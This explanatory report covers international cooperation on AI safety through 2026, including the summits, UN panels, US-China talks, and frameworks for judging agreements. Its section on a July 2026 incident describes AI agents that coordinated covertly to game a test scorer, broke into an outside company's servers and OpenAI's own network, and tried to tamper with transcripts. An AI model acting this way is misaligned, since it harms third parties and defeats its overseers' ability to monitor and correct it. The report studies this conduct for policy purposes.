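# Why it is hard to define a good outcome for international cooperation on AI safety

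## How international talks on AI safety reached their present state

International cooperation on AI safety is the attempt by governments, companies and researchers in different countries to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. It became a regular part of diplomacy in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It now takes place through a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes, a United Nations panel and dialogue and, since 2026, direct talks between the United States and China. These forums produce declarations, reports and contacts between officials, but none can order a company to stop or change what it is building.

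### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the American company OpenAI, belonged to the frontier in the summer of 2026, but it will drop out of the category once enough better systems exist. The boundary is also vague. Courtney Lang, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2024, noted that specialists had no agreed way to tell a "frontier" model from an "advanced" or a "general purpose" one. This is awkward for an agreement, which must specify the systems its duties apply to.

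Misuse is the deliberate harmful use of AI by people, such as a gang having a model write code to break into a hospital's computers and then demanding a ransom. Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, reported that Fred Teng, president of the America China Public Affairs Institute, warned of more automated cyberattacks, more convincing deepfakes, fraud on a larger scale, and biological or chemical risks that are harder to control. Much of Teng's worry is that abilities only governments used to have may soon reach small groups or individuals.

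Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. The worry mostly concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own by running programs and using online services. Suppose an agent copies itself onto rented computers that its developer does not know about. Switching off the original would not stop the copies. Vetting customers and prosecuting offenders are sensible responses to misuse, but they would do little here because nobody meant any harm.

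Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then build their own. A company might have its best model design and run the experiments that lead to the next model, then give that model the same job. This is not harmful in itself, and a company might want it just for the speed. The fear is that the cycle could move too fast for the people responsible for checking each generation, and that a flaw in one model could pass to later ones.

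### Who takes part

The United States and China come first because most of the companies that build frontier AI systems are American or Chinese. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues that this puts the two governments in a unique position to reduce the risks. He thinks they can do so without broadly trusting each other or compromising their national interests.

Only a few companies develop frontier AI. The most important American ones for these talks are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Moonshot is a prominent Chinese developer. These companies hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave, which gives them more influence in the talks than firms in older industries usually had. Most governments outside the United States and China have no frontier company of their own, but they host summits, regulate their own markets and fund some of the testing.

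AI safety institutes do much of that testing. They are public bodies that examine models and develop methods for examining them. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore each set one up between November 2023 and May 2024, and the European Union created an AI Office with a safety unit. Britain has since renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had a part in the events of 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control.

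### The summits and the United Nations

At the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent that established an international network of safety institutes. China did not sign. Lang hoped the network would give its members common concepts and compatible tests, and let them share experts, data and equipment. Specialists disagreed even about what counts as red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and about whether it is enough to judge a model's risks.

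France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the one after that in New Delhi in February 2026. The agenda widened as the name changed from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and then India's AI Impact Summit. During the New Delhi summit, MAP-AI, a coalition drawn from civil society, universities and industry, was already preparing submissions for a new United Nations forum, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

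The General Assembly had created that forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in 2025. Its mandate emphasises development. As quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, governments are to share what they have learned so that AI can serve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and help close digital divides between and within countries. The UN also has a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as independent of governments and companies. The panel launched its preliminary report in New York on 1 July 2026. According to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, the experts warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities.

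Five days later the Dialogue met in Geneva for the first time, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as unequal access to AI, the need for capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. The panel's warning about safeguards is not on that list, though the delegates did not necessarily ignore it. A government with no data centres and few engineers can reasonably think that being left out is the larger danger.

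### The Beijing meeting of May 2026

Two months before Geneva, President Trump made the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. In Beijing, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The White House's summary of the visit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new joint boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

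On 19 May, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that China and the United States had agreed to hold talks. He gave the talks a broad purpose, saying that the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance so that it serves human civilisation and the common welfare, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much narrower purpose, a protocol to keep nonstate actors from getting hold of AI models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Guo's description includes development while Bessent's is entirely about misuse, and neither includes loss of control.

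In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gave much of the credit for putting AI on the agenda to Mythos, a model Anthropic had released only to a limited group. In her view, the model's abilities turned a vague conversation about AI risk into a specific one about cyber vulnerabilities. By her account, Chinese officials at first took it for American hype or a pretext to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American firms would build powerful cyber tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed.

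That is one analyst's reading of what officials in Beijing were thinking. If she is right, the danger they see comes from a rival's advantage in AI as much as from the technology, and one remedy for that advantage is to catch up. Lee expected Beijing both to support rules on misuse and crisis communication and to speed up its own work on agents, where it sees a chance to leap ahead. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the same forum, thought that Mythos had also sharpened concern in both capitals about biosecurity and loss of control.

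### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, the day after the Geneva meeting closed, an AI agent at OpenAI left a request for help where other agents could find it. The company was testing how well several of its models could break into software. Each agent received a flawed program and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a "flag", to prove it had broken in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes (sealed-off virtual computers) and meant them to work separately, without internet access. It also left out many of the safeguards in its public products.

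Some of the 898 tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. They talked on an improvised message board inside a shared store of software packages, which OpenAI had never intended for that use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The agents divided up the work and looked for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July this grew into an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

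About 700 agents joined. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. From 13 July, agents also got back into OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's staff discovered the agents after a security alert on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that its models were responsible.

Accounts of the agents' motive have changed. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) described models focused on obtaining the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained each flag by the intended route. OpenAI's version did not check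 this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, while others declined to take part. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to tamper with transcripts.

By the definition given earlier, this fell short of loss of control. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the test runs and quarantined the model chiefly responsible. But for eleven days nobody intervened, because nobody who could have done so knew there was a reason to. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July had not learned of its significance. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models are now capable enough that real loss-of-control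 incidents are possible.

OpenAI's own figures give some support to a less alarming reading, that the incident may have been a lapse in precautions the company already had. When OpenAI repeated the test with the setup that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But OpenAI produced these figures afterwards, with a monitor it had improved in response to the incident, and the quality of its safeguards was outside the scope of the review that METR and Redwood agreed to do. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar events as agents become more capable.

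The outside inquiry had its own weaknesses, which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, the company could redact what they published, and the transcripts were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used free model access worth about $400,000. Still, they saw far more than outsiders usually do. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI did not have to publish this level of detail, and it is slightly alarming that the world relies on voluntary disclosure to learn of such things.

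The incident changed the debate partly because it gave people who feared loss of control a documented case in which a third party was harmed. Other companies' models were soon implicated too. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month, and that later cases involved Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi-K3. Because Kimi-K3 is a Chinese model, neither the US nor the Chinese government could treat runaway agents as only a foreign problem. If agents can break into a company that has nothing to do with their task, they can presumably do so across a border, and the targeted country's government would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack.

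People drew different lessons from it. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and wrote that it would pace capabilities when safety required it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that safety depends on openness and on giving every defender broad access to AI. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence, as a personal view, that this might be the last warning shot anyone gets. Several heads of American AI companies called for slower frontier development. Trump rejected the idea, and Welch quotes his reason: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

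### Talks without an agreed aim

On 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks agreed in Beijing would begin in September. They began that month as part of the regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi have met twice since then. In Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for AI incidents, CBS News reported, and in November they met in Shenzhen. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

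Bessent told an audience in New York in November that "our interests will not always coincide" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). The dialogue he outlined covers methods of testing models and communication about serious incidents, but includes no commitment to slow development. Later that month he called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A Chinese official could hardly accept an American lead as a joint aim, and many of the delegates in Geneva would have wanted access to the technology more than a lead for either country. All of them favour talks, but they cannot say what would count as success.

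## What "a good outcome" can mean

Scholars of international agreements faced this difficulty long before AI. By the 1990s governments had signed many environmental treaties, and nobody was sure how to tell which had worked. Two political scientists, Oran Young and Arild Underdal, did much to resolve this. They studied regimes, which are the rules, bodies and habits of cooperation that governments build around a shared problem. The distinctions they drew apply fairly well to AI.

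### Output, behaviour change and impact

An agreement can produce results at three levels. Output is what the parties sign or set up, such as a treaty, a committee or a telephone line. Behaviour change is what they then do differently. Impact is the effect on the problem, which for AI safety means the harm avoided. Underdal called the second level "outcome", but this report calls it "behaviour change" to avoid confusion with the broader question of what a good outcome is.

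The Montreal Protocol did well at all three. Governments signed it in 1987 to restrict chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, manufacturers stopped making most of those chemicals, and the ozone layer has slowly begun to recover. Most agreements have more mixed results. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, European governments promised to cut their sulphur emissions to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993. The signatories kept the promise, but several were already on course to do so for their own reasons, so the treaty accounted for much less of the cut than it appears to.

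Suppose two governments promise to warn each other whenever an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. The promise is the output. If a company's security staff then report such a break-in to their government, and an official calls the other government the same day, that is behaviour change. The impact might be that the warned government does not retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. This impact is hard to observe because it is something that did not happen.

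In this example, governments make the promise, but with AI, companies run the agents and are the first to know when one goes wrong. Even a sincere government could not have warned anyone during the eleven days before OpenAI noticed the problem with its own agents in July. An agreement between states therefore changes little unless it also changes what happens inside the companies.

### The baseline and the best case

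The sulphur example shows why it is not enough to compare the world before an agreement with the world after it. The right comparison is with the no-agreement baseline, meaning what would have happened without the agreement. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz built this into a score in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000):

effectiveness = (actual result − no-agreement baseline) ÷ (best achievable result − no-agreement baseline)

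A score of 0 means the agreement made no difference, 1 means it achieved everything an agreement could have, and a negative score means it made things worse. Helm and Sprinz applied the method to European air pollution treaties and found that the treaties had helped but fell well short of the best achievable result.

Here is the same calculation for an imaginary AI agreement, with invented figures. Three observers agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 8% with the agreement in force.

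| Observer | Baseline | Actual | Best achievable | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 10% | 8% | 1% | (8 − 10) ÷ (1 − 10) | 0.22 |
| Diplomat | 10% | 8% | 7% | (8 − 10) ÷ (7 − 10) | 0.67 |
| Critic | 7% | 8% | 1% | (8 − 7) ÷ (1 − 7) | −0.17 |

The researcher thinks that determined governments could have brought the risk down to 1%. They achieved two of the nine possible percentage points of reduction, which is poor. The diplomat accepts the researcher's baseline but believes that no government would have signed anything strong enough to get below 7%. By that standard, the governments achieved two points out of three, which is good. The critic thinks that, without the agreement, public alarm would have forced each government to pass strict laws of its own and the risk would have fallen to 7%. On this view, the agreement did harm because it gave governments an excuse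 not to pass those laws.

These three people agree on what the governments signed, what everyone did afterwards and how dangerous the world now is. The researcher differs from the diplomat only on the best case, and from the critic only on the baseline.

The score is the fall in risk divided by the largest fall the person thinks was possible. The diplomat's score is 0.67 and the researcher's is 0.22, although both believe that the risk fell by two points. Anyone who sees little room for improvement will therefore give a high score to a small achievement. If someone thinks that no agreement could affect the risk, the score is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

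Young's more basic doubt about the method was that both the baseline and the best case rest on guesswork. For sulphur, one can at least measure the actual result in tonnes. For an AI catastrophe, even the "actual" 8% would be somebody's estimate, and researchers' estimates differ enormously. So the score cannot settle whether an AI agreement is good. It is more useful for finding out why two people disagree, since one can ask each of them which of the three numbers they would change.

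The best case also depends on what people value. Helm and Sprinz meant the best result for all the parties together, counting both the cost of cutting pollution and the damage avoided. A strict agreement on AI might delay medical discoveries, slow economic growth or lose a country its military advantage. A government that cares a great deal about these losses will put the best case closer to the baseline, even if it agrees with everyone else about the danger. There may not even be a joint best, because there is no formula for weighing one country's lead against another's loss.

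### Steps and final aims

A modest agreement may still be worth having because of what it leads to. A shared list of definitions will not stop a cyberattack, but any later limits on AI systems would need one. However, anyone who defends an agreement as a step toward others is predicting that those others will follow, and may be wrong.

People expected very different steps from the US-China talks of September 2026. The most demanding proposal was to explore pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow without stopping development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, made this proposal. Paul Triolo, the analyst who had also commented on the Beijing meeting, expected far less. He doubted that a first meeting would solve any major problem and thought that the officials might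 try to agree on basic terms, such as what a frontier model is, according to remarks to Reuters relayed by the Washington Examiner.

*China US launch AI dialogue*, a digest of Chinese commentary, quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who considered a sweeping framework between China and the United States unrealistic. She preferred narrow work on risks the two countries clearly share. Her examples were technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, discussion of terminology and a way to communicate about incidents.

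Even people who agree on the steps may disagree on their order. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. American and Chinese officials started with the alerts. That is easier because a telephone line commits governments to little, but each government still decides for itself whether to report something embarrassing.

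The two governments may also have different goals. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that when they held AI talks in 2024, China seemed to treat them as part of building a calmer relationship, much as it had treated climate talks. The American side was more interested in managing the risks of a particular technology. China's position in September 2026 was similar. Wu and Feng (2026), in *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*, quote the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, and that dialogue with Washington is a natural part of building stable relations. Beijing could reasonably count the talks as a success if relations stay calm, even if no AI system becomes safer.

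### What the two governments agreed in Washington

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The AI talks had opened earlier that week in New York, where Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, although their officials had also met to discuss AI in 2024.

Reports soon conflicted over whether the two sides had set up a way to notify each other of AI incidents. In Roytburg's article, Bessent says the United States had proposed one for incidents related to national security. But on 24 September a *New York Times* reporter asked Guo about Bessent's stronger claim that he and the vice premier had already agreed on a formal mechanism with an emergency hotline. Guo did not confirm it and, according to Beijing Daily's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026), referred the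 reporter to what China had already published and to the department in charge.

This was still unclear when the visit ended. Mills (2026) wrote in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the leaders had agreed only to continue the dialogue and discuss a notification mechanism. He also quoted US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who saw "no specific new AI developments".

The two governments' own documents are better evidence, and they match on this point. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) says the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States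 reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". So the governments promised to create a channel, which is more than agreeing to discuss one, but they did not open it.

They also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, with the next exchange due by November. In the Chinese version, they agreed to establish it, with the next exchange in November.

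Neither government explained what counts as an incident, who would answer the call or how quickly a warning must come. Bessent had spoken of national security, but the published wording is not limited to it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, an American official relying on Bessent's description could decide that it was a commercial matter and say nothing, which would be harder to justify under the published wording.

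The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, emphasized different goals when he briefed reporters. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he speaks of making good use of the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse and abuse of AI, but does not mention the incident channel. One omission from a long briefing may not mean much. However, the July attack was not a case of misuse, so preventing misuse would not address that kind of incident.

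The two sides differed even on vocabulary. The White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is trivial in itself, but it is an unpromising start for anyone who hoped the talks would produce common definitions.

Judged by output, the Washington meeting produced a promised channel and a dialogue with a name and a date. Behaviour change is much harder to find. Neither document obliges a company to test a model, report an incident or slow down. On the morning he met Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. As for impact, the channel could hardly have prevented any harm by the end of the visit, because it did not yet exist.

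The baseline determines how much of even this output counts as new. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May that their governments would talk about AI. Compared with that agreement, the September summit added only the channel and a date for the next exchange. But officials had held their first session just before Xi arrived, and they would quite possibly have delayed it without a summit to prepare for. If so, the visit was partly responsible for the talks as well.

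### How analysts graded the meeting

ABC News asked whether the world was any safer, which is a question about impact. The analysts it consulted thought the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that competition makes substantial cooperation unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the value both countries place on AI for global competition makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Some analysts did expect modest steps that might lead to closer ties later.

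Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, focused more on whether anyone would use the channel. In *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), he saw little progress and thought the notification mechanism unlikely to be useful, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating in a crisis. For example, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon reported that Beijing had declined a call between the two defence chiefs.

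Bresnick's verdict is less harsh than it first appears. He argued that, since neither government wants to slow development, the best available result was for each to understand the other's position on AI safety better. In Helm and Sprinz's terms, his best case is very close to his baseline, so a meeting he considers meagre could score quite high on his own assumptions if that understanding does improve.

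In the same collection, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute described the summit as "pageantry and procrastination". He was grading the whole visit, including trade and Taiwan, and complained that it left little room for substance. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports analysts who thought the AI channel might be the most consequential result of the visit, but they were comparing it with a longer tariff truce and a purchase of American coal. One could agree with them and still think the channel will do very little about AI risk.

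Some of the warmest judgements were about stability between the two countries, which has little to do with AI. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, took the emphasis on working-level contacts, talks between the two militaries and crisis management as a sign of an effort to make that stability "more durable and institutionalized". China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, praised the arrangement as a new and regular platform for managing security risks, and expressed hope that cooperation on technology would become a new support for the relationship. State media were always going to praise Xi's visit, so the praise itself is weak evidence. The reason given is more informative, because it fits what Guo said about the purpose of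 the talks.

The meeting did badly by the standards people had set beforehand. The published results contain nothing about pacing, which the Center for American Progress had wanted the governments to explore, and no definition of a frontier model, which was Triolo's much lower standard for success. Officials may have discussed either topic in private. The Tsinghua scholar had more reason to be pleased, because her list included a way to communicate about incidents.

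Most of these people could accept one another's facts. Bresnick doubts that the line will work in a crisis, while Wang Zichen values it as part of a more settled relationship. The line could easily be part of such a relationship without ever working in a crisis.

### Whether talking is a success in itself

Some analysts would give the United States and China credit just for meeting. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that holding the first meeting of its kind between the two countries was an important step, even though it produced no significant results. The two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. The German Marshall Fund analyst Dylan Welch took a similar view just before the Washington summit. He wrote that past engagement had brought little except frustration, but that talks could still lay a foundation for more serious coordination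 later.

The record of the earlier talks gives only limited support to the usual reasoning that talking builds trust, and that governments which trust each other can later agree on harder things. Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Later in 2024 the two presidents affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached before the 2026 talks.

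The statement followed the talks by only a few months, but it is hard to know whether the talks caused it. The two presidents might have said the same thing without the Geneva meeting, particularly as neither was planning to give a machine control of nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American national laboratory Sandia, judged the results of the talks to be modest. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wrote more bluntly that previous dialogues had ended in failure, although he thought the next attempt could go differently.

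A meeting also doesn't automatically produce understanding. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts to Geneva, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society paper reports that the channel disappeared when the US government changed. Any trust the officials may have built was lost when they left their jobs.

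A better argument for talking does not depend on trust. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, the university's centre for international security and strategy, warns that a government could easily mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for deliberate escalation. A working line between the capitals would help prevent that mistake even if the two sides disliked each other. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, a year after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba, and their leaders used it during the Middle East war of 1967. On this view, contact is valuable because it carries information when it is needed. That is a more demanding test, since officials can hold friendly meetings for years without finding out whether anyone will answer in an emergency.

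Critics reply that talks can take the place of action. A minister who does not want to regulate can say the matter is already under discussion with the other side, and tell legislators who want stricter rules to wait for the next round, while the companies carry on as before. Shared language can make this easier by hiding a disagreement. After the Beijing meeting in May, both governments used the phrase "strategic stability", but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that China gave it a much broader political meaning, including keeping competition within proper limits.

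The objection holds only if the talks displaced some other action. In September 2026 it is hard to find any such action on the American side. Trump had rejected calls to slow frontier development before he met Xi, so the talks probably did not change his plans. Bresnick's view that neither government wanted to slow down suggests the same is true of China. If the alternative was no talks and no action, the talks did little harm and might do some good. The objection would become much stronger if one of the governments were close to adopting real limits and then postponed them for the sake of the dialogue. The baseline would then be better than the agreement, as it was for the critic in the table.

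The scenario exercises that the Tsinghua scholar proposed could test some of this fairly easily. Officials in both capitals could invent a runaway agent, send a warning about it through the new channel on an unannounced night, and time the reply.

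## What governments mean by "safety"

Before running such an exercise, the two governments would have to agree on which events count as safety failures, and they would probably draw up different lists, partly because of language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official in Beijing can use it for an AI agent that escapes from its sandbox, a chatbot that spreads banned political opinions, or a sudden loss of access to foreign chips. English has separate words for safety and security, but governments that write in English have replaced one with the other as their politics changed.

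### The exchange at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi both spoke about AI on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

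Reporters heard one word of this differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on the White House press pool, also reports the word as "robust". But Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports that Trump opposed "globalist" regulation. If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules from anyone, whereas "globalist" would mean he was rejecting rules made abroad, and Congress could still write strict ones.

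Either version would fit Trump's record. He had already dismissed calls for slower development at home. In September his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

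Xi met Trump later the same day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that he asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His message to the wider APEC audience was more commercial. IANS reports that he called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth" and wanted industries to adopt AI more widely and data to cross borders more easily. Both presidents want much more AI, so it would be a mistake to think that one finds it harmless and the other finds it frightening.

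The Americans reported two agreements with China. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails, though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent was more specific, announcing that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports.

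Xinhua's account mentions neither agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism either. Bessent was also imprecise, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target on a routine patrol might fall under the first phrase but not the second. All three men may have been describing the same few minutes of conversation, since "human control" is broad enough to cover everything they reported.

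### The United States: safety as a lead

In its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House described a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan tells officials to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological weapons, and to support research into controlling AI systems, but it treats this work as part of a strategy for staying ahead. Bessent's claim that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models follows the same reasoning. If he is right, losing the lead is itself a safety failure, and a rule that slows American companies could make the country less safe even if it prevented some accidents.

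This helps explain why Trump could speak against regulation at Shenzhen three days after his Commerce Department announced a new and fairly strict rule. Business Standard reports that the rule requires a US licence for advanced American AI chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad when they may not buy the chips at home. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, was still the most advanced one that China could buy under licence.

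The November rule extends a policy from October 2022, when the United States first barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese firms have got around the policy by buying chips through smugglers and shell companies, training models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new rule targets the data centres but does much less about distillation, which lets a developer get comparable results with fewer expensive chips.

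Domestic politics probably affected the timing. Business Standard says the rule came amid the fallout from an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia, which had encouraged members of Congress who wanted tighter controls. But the basic policy is older than the scandal and has continued under a new president.

### China: control at home, standing abroad

Chinese officials have talked about keeping AI under human control since at least October 2023, when Beijing published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*. The initiative also calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty and gives every state an equal right to develop AI. It condemns exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains, a fairly clear reference to American export controls. Beijing therefore considers these controls, which Washington calls a safety measure, a failure of governance.

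In China, control includes the Communist Party's control over what AI systems tell the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots there have had to make the chatbots' output reflect "core socialist values". The government has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and, in 2026, rules on agents and on AI companions with human-like personalities. It has also published a safety framework that covers the loss of control over AI. An American reader who sees "human control" in a Chinese statement may think only of preventing that loss of control.

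Beijing's international ambitions were clearest at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) records that representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement there to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. Asia Times counts new Chinese partnerships at the conference with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, which are probably the 29 signatories minus China.

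Xi used the occasion to ask for shared rules and technical standards. The conference chair's statement went further, calling for early warning of risks, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. This is more than Washington has been willing to endorse, but a chair's statement is not binding. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, says Beijing wants its talks with Washington to give it a fairer and more equitable voice in shaping global governance. Beijing can also gain such a voice by founding an organisation.

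Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are another example. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) describes China as seeking wide adoption abroad for its cheaper, open models, while American companies mostly keep theirs closed. A health ministry in a poor country can run an open model on its own computers, and no foreign company can switch it off. People worried about misuse see this as a problem, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after discovering that it helps people write malware.

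### Europe and Britain

The European Union wrote its idea of safety into law in its AI Act of 2024, which deals with two different kinds of harm. The older part of the law protects people from decisions that AI systems make about them. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict rules for uses that could harm people's rights, such as software that screens job applicants.

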